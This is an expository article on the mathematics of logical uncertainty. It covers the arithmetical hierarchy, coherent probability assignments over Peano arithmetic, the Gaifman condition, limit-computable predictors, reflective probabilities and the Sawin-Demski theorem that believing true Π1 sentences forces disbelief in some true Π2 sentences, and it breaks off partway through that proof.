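# Logical induction and the limits on believing true arithmetical sentences

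## Arithmetical sentences, their complexity and the probabilities assigned to them

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that more thinking could remove without new observations of the world. For example, someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running may still not know what it will print, because nobody has worked through the program. Mathematicians are similarly uncertain about open conjectures, and they believe some more firmly than others. A theory of logical uncertainty assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements and gives rules for how those numbers should change as calculation continues.

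The philosopher and logician Hilary Putnam put two conditions on a project of this kind. As *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) restates them, the language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it should contain at least arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. The two conditions are in tension, as a simple question about universal claims shows.

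In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that if a reasoner tests the claim "every number has property R" on 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, and the claim is true, the reasoner's probability for it should approach 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists this requirement among the things one might want from good mathematical reasoning, although the paper's own algorithm, the logical inductor, does not meet it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski started from the same idea in 2013. According to the abstract in *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, they proved that the requirement, together with some plausible coherence conditions, forces arbitrarily low probabilities on certain true sentences that are only slightly more complex.

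### Peano arithmetic and its unintended models

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms describe the successor operation, addition and multiplication, and they include a principle of induction for every property that the language can express. There are infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them. A program can therefore list every theorem of PA by going through all possible proofs, but no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem.

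"True" will always mean true of the standard numbers, the ones reached by counting up from 0. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some sentences that are true in this sense cannot be proved. An example is Con(PA), the sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". Con(PA) is true because the axioms of PA are true and so do not lead to a contradiction, but PA does not prove it.

It follows that adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA produces no contradiction. Any set of axioms free of contradiction has a model, that is, a structure in which all of them hold. So some structure satisfies every axiom of PA and also contains an element with the property "encodes a proof of 0 = 1". This element cannot be 0, 1 or any other standard number, because for each of those PA proves, by a finite check, that it encodes no such proof. The element must therefore be larger than every standard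 number. Logicians call a structure with such extra elements a non-standard model. Every theorem of PA holds in it, so a reasoner using only PA cannot rule it out.

### Four kinds of sentence

The pattern of "for all" and "there is" at the front of a sentence determines how far a search can go towards settling it. In the table, R stands for a property or relation that a program can check in any case.

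| Level | Form | Example | What a finite search can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π1 | for all x, R(x) | Goldbach's conjecture: every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes | refute it, if it is false |
| Σ1 | there is an x with R(x) | some even number above 2 is not a sum of two primes | confirm it, if it is true |
| Π2 | for all x there is a y with R(x,y) | for every x there is a y above x such that y and y + 2 are both prime | neither, in general |
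| Σ2 | there is an x such that for all y, R(x,y) | beyond some x there are no more twin primes | neither, in general |

Negating a Π sentence gives a Σ sentence of the same level, and vice versa. Further alternations of quantifiers give Π3, Σ3 and so on. The formal definition that Mercier and colleagues use starts from a formula whose quantifiers all have a bound, such as "for all x below 100". A program can evaluate such a formula by checking every case.

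Some statements are lower in the arithmetical hierarchy than they look. The Riemann hypothesis concerns complex numbers, but *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets* (Calude, Jurgensen and Legg, 2000) classes it as Π1 because it is equivalent to the claim that a certain computable inequality holds for every n. The twin prime conjecture, in its usual form, is the Π2 claim that for every x there is a pair of twin primes above x. Finding a pair for one x leaves infinitely many others to check, and a search that finds no pair may have stopped too soon. A stronger claim can be Π1, for instance that a pair of twin primes starts between 10^(n−1) and 10^n for every n. A proof of this claim would also prove the original conjecture, but a counterexample would leave the original open.

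At the lowest level, PA proves every true Σ1 sentence but not every true Π1 sentence. If a Σ1 sentence ∃x R(x) is true, the calculation that verifies R(x) for a suitable x can be written out as a proof in PA. A Π1 sentence that PA leaves undecided must therefore be true, because if it were false, its negation would be a true Σ1 sentence and PA would prove it. At the second level this inference fails, and undecided sentences may be true or false.

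For every Π1 sentence, checking some finite number of cases is enough to settle whether it is true. If the sentence is false, that number is the position of the first counterexample, and if it is true, any number will do. But Calude and colleagues show that no program can compute such a number, or even an upper bound for it, from the sentence. For any given program, "for all n, this program does not halt within n steps" is a Π1 sentence. If we could compute a bound b for it, we could run the program for b steps and know whether it ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs. So however many cases of Goldbach's conjecture have been confirmed, there is no general method for establishing that they are enough.

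### Predictors and coherence

A predictor is a computable procedure that gives each sentence φ a rational probability P_n(φ) at each stage n. Garrabrant and colleagues picture it as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column at each stage. If P_n(φ) approaches a value as n grows, that value is the limit probability P_∞(φ). A predictor is convergent if it has a limit probability for every sentence.

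A crude predictor of this kind gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof of that sentence, and probability 1 from then on. It converges because each sentence's probability changes at most once. For more ambitious methods, convergence can be hard to establish. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), for example, contains an algorithm whose values tend to 1 on provable sentences and to 0 on refutable ones, where the limit is taken as more and more double negations are added to the front of the sentence. The paper leaves open whether the values converge on undecidable sentences.

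The crude predictor has an obvious defect. If PA decides neither φ nor its negation, both get limit probability 0, although one of them must be true. Coherence excludes this. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if

- P(φ) = 1 whenever PA proves φ, and
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

Two consequences will come up often. First, P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1, because "φ or not φ" is a theorem and its two halves exclude each other. Second, if PA proves that φ implies ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). The reason is that φ and "not ψ" then exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) is the probability of "φ or not ψ" and cannot exceed 1. Substituting 1 − P(ψ) for P(not ψ) gives the inequality.

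A coherent assignment P can be pictured as weights on a tree. If all sentences are listed as φ1, φ2, φ3, and so on, the tree forks first over whether φ1 holds, then over φ2, and so on. The weight of each branch is the probability of the conjunction of the choices made along it. By the addition rule, this equals the sum of the weights of the branch's two continuations, and a branch that contradicts PA has weight 0. These weights determine a probability measure on the infinite paths. The paths that never run into a contradiction are the complete consistent theories extending PA, where "complete" means that the theory contains every sentence or its negation. P(φ) is the total weight of the theories that contain φ. Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent assignment arises from such a measure. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from this result.

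Each of these theories describes some model of PA. Qiaochu Yuan (2016, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*) therefore explains coherent uncertainty as uncertainty about which model of PA is the real system of numbers. If P(Con(PA)) = 0.7, 30 per cent of the weight lies on theories that only non-standard models satisfy. Learning that PA is consistent would remove that 30 per cent and rescale the rest. One path through the tree consists of exactly the true sentences, but coherence does not require that path, or the region around it, to carry any particular weight.

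### Why coherence can only hold in the limit

Requiring P_n to be coherent at every stage would rule out uncertainty about theorems not yet proved, which the theory is meant to allow. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms, so "1 + 1 = 2" provably implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognised it by 1950.

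No program can compute a coherent P exactly with rational values. If one could, we could use it to walk down the tree, choosing a continuation with positive weight at every fork, since there always is one. The walk would produce a complete consistent theory extending PA, and a program could decide which sentences belong to it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, rules out such a theory.

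Theories of logical uncertainty require the limiting probabilities P_∞ to be coherent, but require less at the finite stages. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a predictor could satisfy it while giving a theorem arbitrary values until its proof appears. Much of the work on logical uncertainty concerns what else to require at the finite stages. The limits on believing true sentences, however, already arise from P_∞.

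### What a sequence of guesses can reach

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considered a machine that answers "yes" or "no" to a question, may change its answer any finite number of times, and counts as right if its last answer is right. The machine does not have to announce when it has finished, so the user never learns that an answer is the last. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The limit of such a computable sequence of guesses is called limit-computable.

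Putnam proved that the limit-computable properties are exactly those that have both a Σ2 and a Π2 definition. A limit-computable property has both because the guesses about each x eventually settle. So x has the property exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ2 condition, and exactly when every stage has a later one with the guess "yes", which is a Π2 condition.

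Another description of the same class makes it easier to reason about. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of the form "does this program halt?" No program can do the oracle's job, but programs with access to the oracle could compute exactly the limit-computable properties. Logicians call this equivalence the limit lemma and credit it to Joseph Shoenfield; *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) gives it in modern form.

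If the guesses g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on about a question eventually settle, we can use the oracle to find the final answer. For each t in turn, we ask the oracle whether a program that searches for a later guess different from g(t) would ever halt. Because the guesses settle, the oracle eventually answers "no", and the g(t) for which it does so is the final answer.

For the other direction, we can imitate a program that uses the oracle without using the oracle ourselves. At stage s, we run the program for at most s steps. Whenever it queries whether some other program halts, we run that other program for s steps and answer "yes" if it has halted by then and "no" otherwise. If the original program gives no answer within its s steps, we guess "no". Early guesses may be wrong, but the run with the real oracle makes only finitely many queries, so from some stage on, all our answers match the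 oracle's and our guess is correct.

The same analysis applies to the limit probabilities of a convergent predictor. We can find P_∞(φ) to within 1/1000 by asking the oracle, for each t in turn, whether any later value differs from P_t(φ) by more than 1/1000, and stopping at the first "no". Deciding whether P_∞(φ) is exactly 1 is harder, because it takes infinitely many such checks.

A halting oracle decides any Π1 or Σ1 sentence with one query, but it does not decide every sentence of the second level. Whether a program with access to a halting oracle ever halts is a Σ2 question, and Turing's argument carries over unchanged to show that no program with a halting oracle answers it in every case. This limits the probabilities that a convergent predictor can assign. Suppose its limit P_∞ is coherent and gives every true Σ2 and Π2 sentence a value above 1/2. The false ones are negations of true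 ones, so they would all have values below 1/2. Guessing "true" whenever P_n(φ) exceeds 1/2 would then converge to the right answer for every Σ2 and Π2 sentence, which is impossible. So any convergent predictor with a coherent limit gives at least one true sentence of the second level a limit probability of 1/2 or less.

### A predictor that checks instances

A predictor can still succeed at the first level. For example, it can deal with "for all x, R(x)" by checking R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on. After n successful checks, it gives the sentence probability 1 − 1/(n+2). If it finds a counterexample, it lowers the probability to 0 and keeps it there.

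Suppose a rule gives a universal sentence probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successful checks, and probability 0 once a check fails. The probability is 1/2 before any check, 0.9 after 8 successes and 0.99 after 98. For Goldbach's conjecture, it has risen with every case checked so far. For the claim that x² + x + 41 is always prime, it rises from x = 0 to x = 39, where it reaches 41/42, or about 0.976. At x = 40, x² + x + 41 equals 1,681, which is 41 times 41, so the probability falls to 0.

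Every true Π1 sentence gets limit probability 1 in this way, and every false one gets 0. If each Σ1 sentence receives 1 minus the value of its negation, the predictor also ends up right about all Σ1 sentences. It changes direction at most once per sentence. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, describes the yes-or-no version. He argues that anyone who accepts proof search, which can change a "no" to a "yes" once, as a way of gaining knowledge should also accept a method that can change a "yes" to a "no" once. However, no finite stage carries a guarantee. A value of 0.99 means only that 98 checks succeeded, and the value of a false sentence can stay high for longer than any computable bound.

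The predictor also approaches certainty of Con(PA), which its base theory, PA, does not prove, by checking numbers one at a time to see whether each codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. In terms of the tree, any coherent assignment that agrees with the predictor in the limit puts all its weight on theories that contain every true Π1 sentence.

The answer to the opening question could be a plain yes if there were only Π1 and Σ1 sentences, but these have consequences among more complex sentences. Suppose "there is an x such that for all y, R(x,y)" is true, and x = 5 makes it true. Then "for all y, R(5,y)" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the Σ2 sentence. PA together with all true Π1 sentences therefore proves every true Σ2 sentence, and it proves no false one, because true premises have only true consequences. A sequence of guesses that settled correctly on what this theory proves would settle the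 truth of every Σ2 sentence, and no such sequence exists. Godziszewski derives the same conclusion from a theorem that Robert Jeroslow published in 1975: trial and error can pick out all the true Π1 sentences, but not everything that follows from them.

If "for all y, R(5,y)" has limit probability 1, coherence requires the Σ2 sentence it implies to have limit probability 1 too. Unlike yes-or-no guesses, probabilities can settle at intermediate values such as 0.6 or 0.01. Sawin and Demski found that the low values must fall on true Π2 sentences.

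## Why beliefs cannot be restricted to the standard numbers

In the example with P(Con(PA)) = 0.7, 30 per cent of the weight lies on theories that only non-standard models satisfy. Forbidding weight on such theories would restrict beliefs to the numbers we count with, but it would also remove all uncertainty about arithmetic and make the probabilities too complex for any formula of arithmetic to define.

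### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman stated the rule that forbids such weight in 1964, and Scott and Krauss (1966) named it after him. A coherent assignment P satisfies the Gaifman condition if, for every formula ψ(x),

P(there is an x with ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or ... or ψ(n)).

Each disjunction implies the next, so the probabilities on the right never decrease and have a limit. Each disjunction also implies the sentence on the left, so coherence alone guarantees that the limit is at most the probability on the left. The condition also requires the two to be equal. Negating the sentences on both sides gives the version for universal sentences, in which the probability of "for all x, ψ(x)" is the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0) and ... and ψ(n)".

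Let ψ(x) be "x encodes a proof of 0 = 1". PA refutes each of the disjunctions, so their probabilities are all 0 and have limit 0. The Gaifman condition therefore requires the negation of Con(PA) to have probability 0, which rules out the example's value of 0.3.

The condition is natural if a universal claim is treated as a claim about a list. In an example from Mercier and colleagues, the swans form a sequence, so "all swans are white" amounts to "the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on", and nobody who had seen the whole sequence could still be uncertain about it. Mercier and colleagues also argue that the condition follows from the choice of models alone. On their account, if every model under consideration contains only the things on the list, an assignment must satisfy the condition as long as it gives probability 1 to whatever holds in all these models and adds the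 probabilities of incompatible sentences.

This is correct for the pure language of arithmetic, because the standard numbers are then the only model. With extra predicates it needs a further assumption. Suppose there is an infinite row of swans, exactly one of which is black, and a language with only names for the swans, "equals" and "is black". Any sentence in this language names finitely many swans, so its truth value is the same for every position of the black swan beyond the named ones. Let that truth value, 1 or 0, be the sentence's probability. "Some swan is black" then has probability 1, although "one of the first n swans is black" has probability 0 for every n. This assignment is additive over finitely many incompatible sentences but not over infinitely many. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) rules out such assignments with a separate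 axiom, which requires the probability that some object has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n objects has it.

### Certainty of every true sentence

A coherent assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Mercier and colleagues prove this one level of the hierarchy at a time. (Their statement of the theorem has a product in the additivity clause where it should have a sum.)

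Sentences whose quantifiers all have bounds are at the bottom of the arithmetical hierarchy. A finite calculation settles each of them, and PA can reproduce the calculation, so PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones. Coherence then requires the true ones to have probability 1 and the false ones probability 0.

Suppose the claim holds for the Π sentences at some level, and take a Σ sentence one level higher. It has the form "there is an x with ψ(x)", where each instance ψ(k) is a Π sentence at the lower level.

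- If the Σ sentence is true, some instance ψ(k) is true and so has probability 1. Since ψ(k) implies the Σ sentence, that has probability 1 too.
- If the Σ sentence is false, every instance is false and has probability 0. The probability of a disjunction is at most the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so "ψ(0) or ... or ψ(n)" has probability 0 for every n. By the Gaifman condition, the Σ sentence has probability 0.

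Each Π sentence of the higher level is equivalent to the negation of a Σ sentence of that level, so it also gets the right value. Repeating the step covers all the levels, and PA proves each arithmetical sentence equivalent to a sentence at some level.

The argument uses the Gaifman condition only for false Σ sentences. Mercier and colleagues start their induction at Σ1 because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but a false Σ1 sentence, such as the negation of Con(PA), already needs the condition.

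Two applications of the condition are enough to fix the probability of the twin prime conjecture, one for each possible truth value. If the conjecture is true, then for each x PA proves "there is a pair of twin primes above x" by exhibiting a pair. The conjunction of any finite number of these sentences therefore has probability 1, and by the condition so does the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, no twin primes occur above some k. Each instance of "there are no twin primes above k" is provable, so the condition gives that sentence probability 1, and the conjecture then has probability 0.

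Beliefs restricted to the standard numbers would put all their weight on a single path in the tree of theories, the path of true sentences. No convergent predictor can have beliefs like these as its limit, because every coherent limit of a convergent predictor gives some true sentence of the second level a probability of at most 1/2.

### Truth has no arithmetical definition

Even with an oracle stronger than a halting oracle, such as one for programs that themselves use a halting oracle, or any longer finite tower of such oracles, the probabilities a program computes can still be described by a formula of arithmetic. An assignment of probabilities P is arithmetically definable if some formula specifies, for each sentence φ and each n, a rational number within 2^(−n) of P(φ). Computable and limit-computable assignments are definable in this sense, as are many far more complex ones.

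By Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no formula True(x) holds of exactly the code numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. The usual proof uses the diagonal lemma, which provides, for any formula, a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "the code number of G does not satisfy this formula". If True(x) defined truth, the G for True(x) would be true exactly when it was not true. *Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems* derives the theorem from incompleteness instead. If the theorems of a theory are all true and form a definable set, the theory leaves some sentence undecided. The set of all true sentences leaves none undecided, so it cannot be definable.

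Suppose P satisfies the Gaifman condition and some formula defines it. Then another formula expresses "for every n, the nth approximation to P(φ) is within 2^(−n) of 1". This formula holds of exactly the sentences with probability 1. Those are the true sentences, so the formula defines truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

The obstacle is that no single formula can define truth for every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A formula can define truth for the sentences of any one level, and therefore their correct probabilities, but each further level needs a more complex formula. Some theorists keep the condition despite this, as Marcus Hutter and his co-authors do for the prior in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012).

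### Gaifman and Snir's empirical probabilities

Gaifman and Snir noted that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability that assigns 1 to every true arithmetical sentence. They could accept certainty about arithmetic because they were studying uncertainty about the empirical world. Their language adds a few empirical symbols to the language of arithmetic, such as H, where H(13) might mean that toss 13 of a coin lands heads. A "world" is any interpretation of the empirical symbols over the standard numbers. H(13) is true in some worlds and false in others, but the twin prime conjecture has the same truth value in all of them.

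An elementary sentence combines statements such as H(13) using "and", "or" and "not", without quantifiers. The probabilities of elementary sentences determine the probability of every other sentence through repeated use of the Gaifman condition. For independent tosses with a chance c of heads, where c is strictly between 0 and 1, a particular pattern of k heads and m tails has probability c^k(1 − c)^m. The probability of "Every toss lands heads" is then the limit of c^n as n grows, which is 0. "For every toss there is a later one that lands heads" has probability 1.

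Gaifman and Snir therefore call a probability definable when its values on elementary sentences are definable. By this standard, coin tossing with a computable c is even computable, although no formula defines the probabilities of all sentences of the language.

In Gaifman and Snir's framework, as someone learns the result of each toss, the conditional probability of any sentence tends to 1 in the worlds where it is true and to 0 in the worlds where it is false, except in a set of worlds with total probability 0. A hypothesis that starts at probability 0 stays there whatever the evidence, and they call it dogmatic to assign 0 to a consistent sentence. They show that avoiding dogmatism for wider classes of hypotheses requires more complex probabilities, even on the elementary sentences.

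Mercier and colleagues object that this notion of definability leaves out most of the language. Elementary sentences use nothing from arithmetic except names for numbers, and the point of including arithmetic was to express more complex hypotheses. They also consider requiring definable probabilities up to some fixed level of the hierarchy, but reject this because computable probabilities would then cover only sentences with bounded quantifiers.

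The objection is weaker in statistics. A statistician can specify a model of coin tossing completely without being able to work out all its consequences. But the framework is no help with logical uncertainty, because it assumes that the reasoner is already certain of every arithmetical truth.

### No program computes a coherent assignment

Without the Gaifman condition, the only remaining requirement is coherence. Mercier and colleagues weaken their requirement in the same way, replacing truth in the standard model with provability in PA. No coherent assignment is computable, though some are definable.

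We have seen that no program can give the exact rational values of a coherent P, since we could use it to walk down the tree of theories. A program might instead approximate these values to any requested accuracy. Approximations can never confirm that a branch has weight exactly 0, since a small enough positive weight always remains possible. But if a branch has positive weight, a sufficiently accurate approximation will show it.

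At each fork, we can therefore approximate the weights of both continuations in parallel, ever more accurately, and take the first one we find to be positive. The two weights add up to the positive weight of the branch so far, so at least one is positive and the search always ends. Mercier and colleagues choose the leftmost continuation with positive weight, but a program cannot follow that rule, because if the left continuation has weight 0, the program might go on approximating that weight for ever without establishing that it is 0.

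Every finite part of the resulting path has positive weight, so it is consistent. Any proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so the whole path is consistent too. The path is therefore a complete, consistent theory extending PA, and we have a program that decides which sentences belong to it. Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem rules out such a program.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a forum post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, gives a shorter argument, in which a computable coherent P would let a program separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. The program could approximate P(φ) to within 1/4, then answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes.

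This is impossible. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to S". If the program answers "no", PA proves that it does, because the run is a finite computation. PA therefore proves S, and the answer should have been "yes". If the program answers "yes", PA proves that it does not answer "no", so PA refutes S, and the answer should have been "no".

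Mercier and colleagues' last theorem rules out coherent assignments whose probabilities a program can approach from one side, whether from below or from above. Some quantities are not computable, but a program can list better and better lower bounds for them. At any time, the user knows that the quantity is at least 0.4, for example, but not how much larger it is. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ) in a coherent assignment, a lower bound for "not φ" gives an upper bound for φ. With lower bounds for every sentence, we could therefore enclose each probability from both sides and compute it.

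The paper concludes that a computable inductive logic cannot require certainty of all theorems. One option it mentions is to require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B.

### A coherent assignment from a halting oracle

A program with a halting oracle can produce a coherent assignment by the Lindenbaum construction, a standard way of extending a consistent theory to a complete one. We list all sentences as φ1, φ2, φ3, … and begin with PA. For each sentence, we ask the oracle whether a search for a refutation of it from PA and the sentences added so far would ever halt. If it would, we add the sentence's negation, and otherwise we add the sentence itself.

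No step introduces a contradiction, because a sentence that the theory so far does not refute is consistent with it, and if the theory does refute the sentence, the negation was already a consequence. The final theory contains every sentence or its negation, so giving probability 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to the others is coherent. Mercier and colleagues credit Solomon Feferman with observing in 1960 that PA can define complete consistent extensions of itself in this way.

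The limit lemma turns the construction into a sequence of computable guesses. At stage s, we search for refutations for only s steps and add each sentence unless we find one. If a refutation of φ5 turns up later, we replace φ5 by its negation and reconsider everything after it. The choices for the first n sentences can change at most 2^n − 1 times, because each change turns some "add" into "add the negation" and leaves the earlier choices unchanged. But Mercier and colleagues doubt that probabilities known only as the limit of such guesses are of any use.

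PA refutes neither Con(PA) nor its negation, so the construction adds whichever comes first in the list. If the negation comes first, the resulting theory has only non-standard models. For any computable order, the theory contains some false sentence of the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because its probabilities are limit-computable and every sentence has probability 0 or 1.

If the assignment uses only the values 0 and 1, it cannot be updated by conditioning, because conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes nothing and conditioning on one with probability 0 is undefined. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several completions. They add different finite sets of empirical statements to PA, complete each resulting theory, and give the completions positive rational weights that sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions that contain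 it, so it is still limit-computable.

The same method works for purely arithmetical uncertainty. If a completion of PA + Con(PA) has weight 0.7 and a completion of PA + ¬Con(PA) has weight 0.3, their mixture gives Con(PA) probability 0.7.

A finite mixture is still dogmatic. PA has infinitely many complete consistent extensions, so at least one is not in the mixture. For each theory in the mixture, this extension contains a sentence that the theory refutes. The conjunction of these sentences is consistent with PA but has probability 0.

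An infinite mixture avoids the problem. If the oracle says that the nth sentence on the list is consistent with PA, we complete PA together with that sentence. Otherwise, we complete PA alone. We give the nth completion weight 2^(−n), so every sentence consistent with PA has positive probability. The completions after the nth have total weight 2^(−n), so a program with a halting oracle can approximate any sentence's probability using finitely many completions. Non-dogmatic coherent assignments can therefore be limit-computable.

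### Assignments that describe their own probabilities

The standard numbers cause a different difficulty if the language can refer to its own probabilities. By Tarski's theorem, a language that contains arithmetic cannot have a predicate for its own truth. In a paper announced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed that such a language could instead have a symbol for its own probabilities, if we allow a very small error.

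Let Pr be a new symbol, meant to stand for the assignment P. The reflection principle is the requirement that, for every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) lies in an open interval with rational endpoints, P therefore assigns probability 1 to Pr(φ) lying in that interval. Conversely, if "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" has positive probability, then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. If P(φ) were below a, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) being below a, and "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" would have probability 0. The same argument applies if P(φ) were above b.

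*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a forum post presenting the result, gives the example of a sentence W equivalent to "the probability of W is less than 30 per cent". If P(W) were below 0.3, the reflection principle would make "Pr(W) < 0.3" certain, and W would have probability 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, "Pr(W) > 0.3" would be certain, and W would have probability 0. So P(W) must be 0.3. P is then certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower bounds around 0.3, but it gives probability 0.3 to "Pr(W) is slightly below 0.3" and 0.7 to "Pr(W) is at least 0.3". If the principle required certainty about the exact value, P(W) = 0.3 would also lead to a contradiction.

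Christiano and his co-authors used Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some coherent P satisfies the principle. They matched each coherent assignment Q with the collection of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the correct intervals for Q. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection and therefore satisfies the principle, but it gives no method for computing that assignment.

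Every assignment of this kind gives probability 0 to the standard theories. A standard theory is a complete theory that contains all true arithmetical sentences and treats Pr as a function with ordinary real values. The last condition means that there is a function f from sentences to real numbers such that the theory contains "a < Pr(φ) < b" exactly when a < f(φ) < b.

For the proof, let G be a sentence that the base theory proves equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1".

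1. If P(G) were less than 1, the reflection principle would make "Pr(G) < 1" certain. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1 after all. Therefore P(G) = 1, and "Pr(G) < 1" has probability 1.
2. Since P(G) = 1, the reflection principle also gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n", for every positive whole number n.
3. A coherent assignment corresponds to a countably additive measure on complete theories, so infinitely many conditions that each have probability 1, when we can list them as a sequence, also have probability 1 together. With probability 1, then, a theory contains "Pr(G) < 1" and also "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n" for every n.
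4. In a standard theory, f(G) would be a real number below 1 and above every 1 − 1/n. No real number is. The standard theories therefore have probability 0.

All the probability goes to theories in which Pr(G) is less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount, meaning a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every standard n. If the base theory also includes the principle that any value below 1 is below 1 − 1/n for some n, the Gaifman condition fails as badly as it can, because "There is an n with Pr(G) < 1 − 1/n" has probability 1 while each finite disjunction of its instances has probability 0.

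The result holds even if the base theory contains every true arithmetical sentence, so it applies even to an assignment that is right about everything that does not mention Pr. Its proof depends on countable additivity. If weights only have to add over finitely many incompatible possibilities, a reflective assignment can spread all its weight over standard theories. The condition "Pr(G) lies strictly between 1 − 1/n and 1" then has weight 1 for each n, although no standard theory satisfies all these conditions together. Countable additivity fails in the same way in the example of the black swan that stands beyond every position in the row.

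A reflective assignment also cannot be certain that it is coherent and reflective. If it were, it would be certain of step 1's conclusion that Pr(G) = 1. Since G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1", it would then give G probability 0, although P(G) = 1.

Reflection is still compatible with limit-computability. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* replaces the new symbol with a formula that defines the assignment itself, and constructs the assignment in two steps. The procedure first searches for a proof, in the base theory, that the assignment does not have some finite pattern of values. If it finds one, it outputs that pattern. A consistent base theory never proves such a statement, because it could then also prove that the search ends with this proof and that the assignment does have the pattern, which is a contradiction.

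One procedure uses a halting oracle to carry out the Lindenbaum construction on a theory in which Pr is coherent and reflective. It finds the probability of φ by searching for narrow intervals in which the completed theory places Pr(φ), which removes any infinitesimal part. However, the base theory can prove almost nothing specific about the resulting probabilities. Because a formula of arithmetic defines these probabilities, Tarski's theorem implies that they do not satisfy the Gaifman condition.

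## Believing every true Π1 sentence means disbelieving a true Π2 sentence

The Gaifman condition fixes the right probability for sentences at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and no computable sequence of probabilities can approach all those values. A weaker requirement, which concerns only the first level, is that a predictor approach certainty of every true Π1 sentence. The instance-checking predictor is a program that meets this requirement. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California found that any program that meets it and also respects a few basic laws of probability gives very low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences. MIRI released their technical report in December 2014 as *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*.

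The result has two versions. In the abstract, some short true Π2 sentences have "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities". In a stronger version from online discussions, some true Π2 sentence has limit probability 0. The abstract also mentions "some plausible coherence properties" without listing them. One short argument proves both versions using only a small part of coherence.

### What the proof assumes

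The proof needs four assumptions about a predictor P_n:

- A program computes P_n(φ) from n and φ.
- If φ is a true Π1 sentence, P_n(φ) tends to 1 as n grows.
- If P_n(φ) tends to 1 and PA proves that φ implies ψ, then P_n(ψ) tends to 1 too.
- For every sentence φ, P_n(φ) + P_n(not φ) tends to 1.

Any predictor with a coherent limit satisfies the last two conditions. But they are weaker than coherence, and they do not require P_n(φ) to have a limit for every φ.

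These assumptions imply that there is a true Π2 sentence G such that, for every positive integer k, P_n(G) < 1/k at infinitely many stages n. So if P_n(G) has a limit, that limit is 0.

### A sentence about its own probability

The diagonal lemma provides the sentence G. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts, Gödel used the lemma to construct a sentence that a theory proves equivalent to "this theory does not prove this sentence". We can replace the claim about provability with a claim about probability, as long as a formula of arithmetic expresses it. Because a program computes P_n, such a formula exists: it describes a run of the program on a given stage and a given sentence, with an output below 1/k. The lemma then gives a sentence G for which PA proves

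G if and only if, for every k and m, there is an n > m with P_n(G) < 1/k.

Here k is any positive whole number. We can check whether P_n(G) < 1/k by running the program, so G is a Π2 sentence, with the form "for all ... there is ...". G is true exactly when its own probability keeps returning to values as small as we like.

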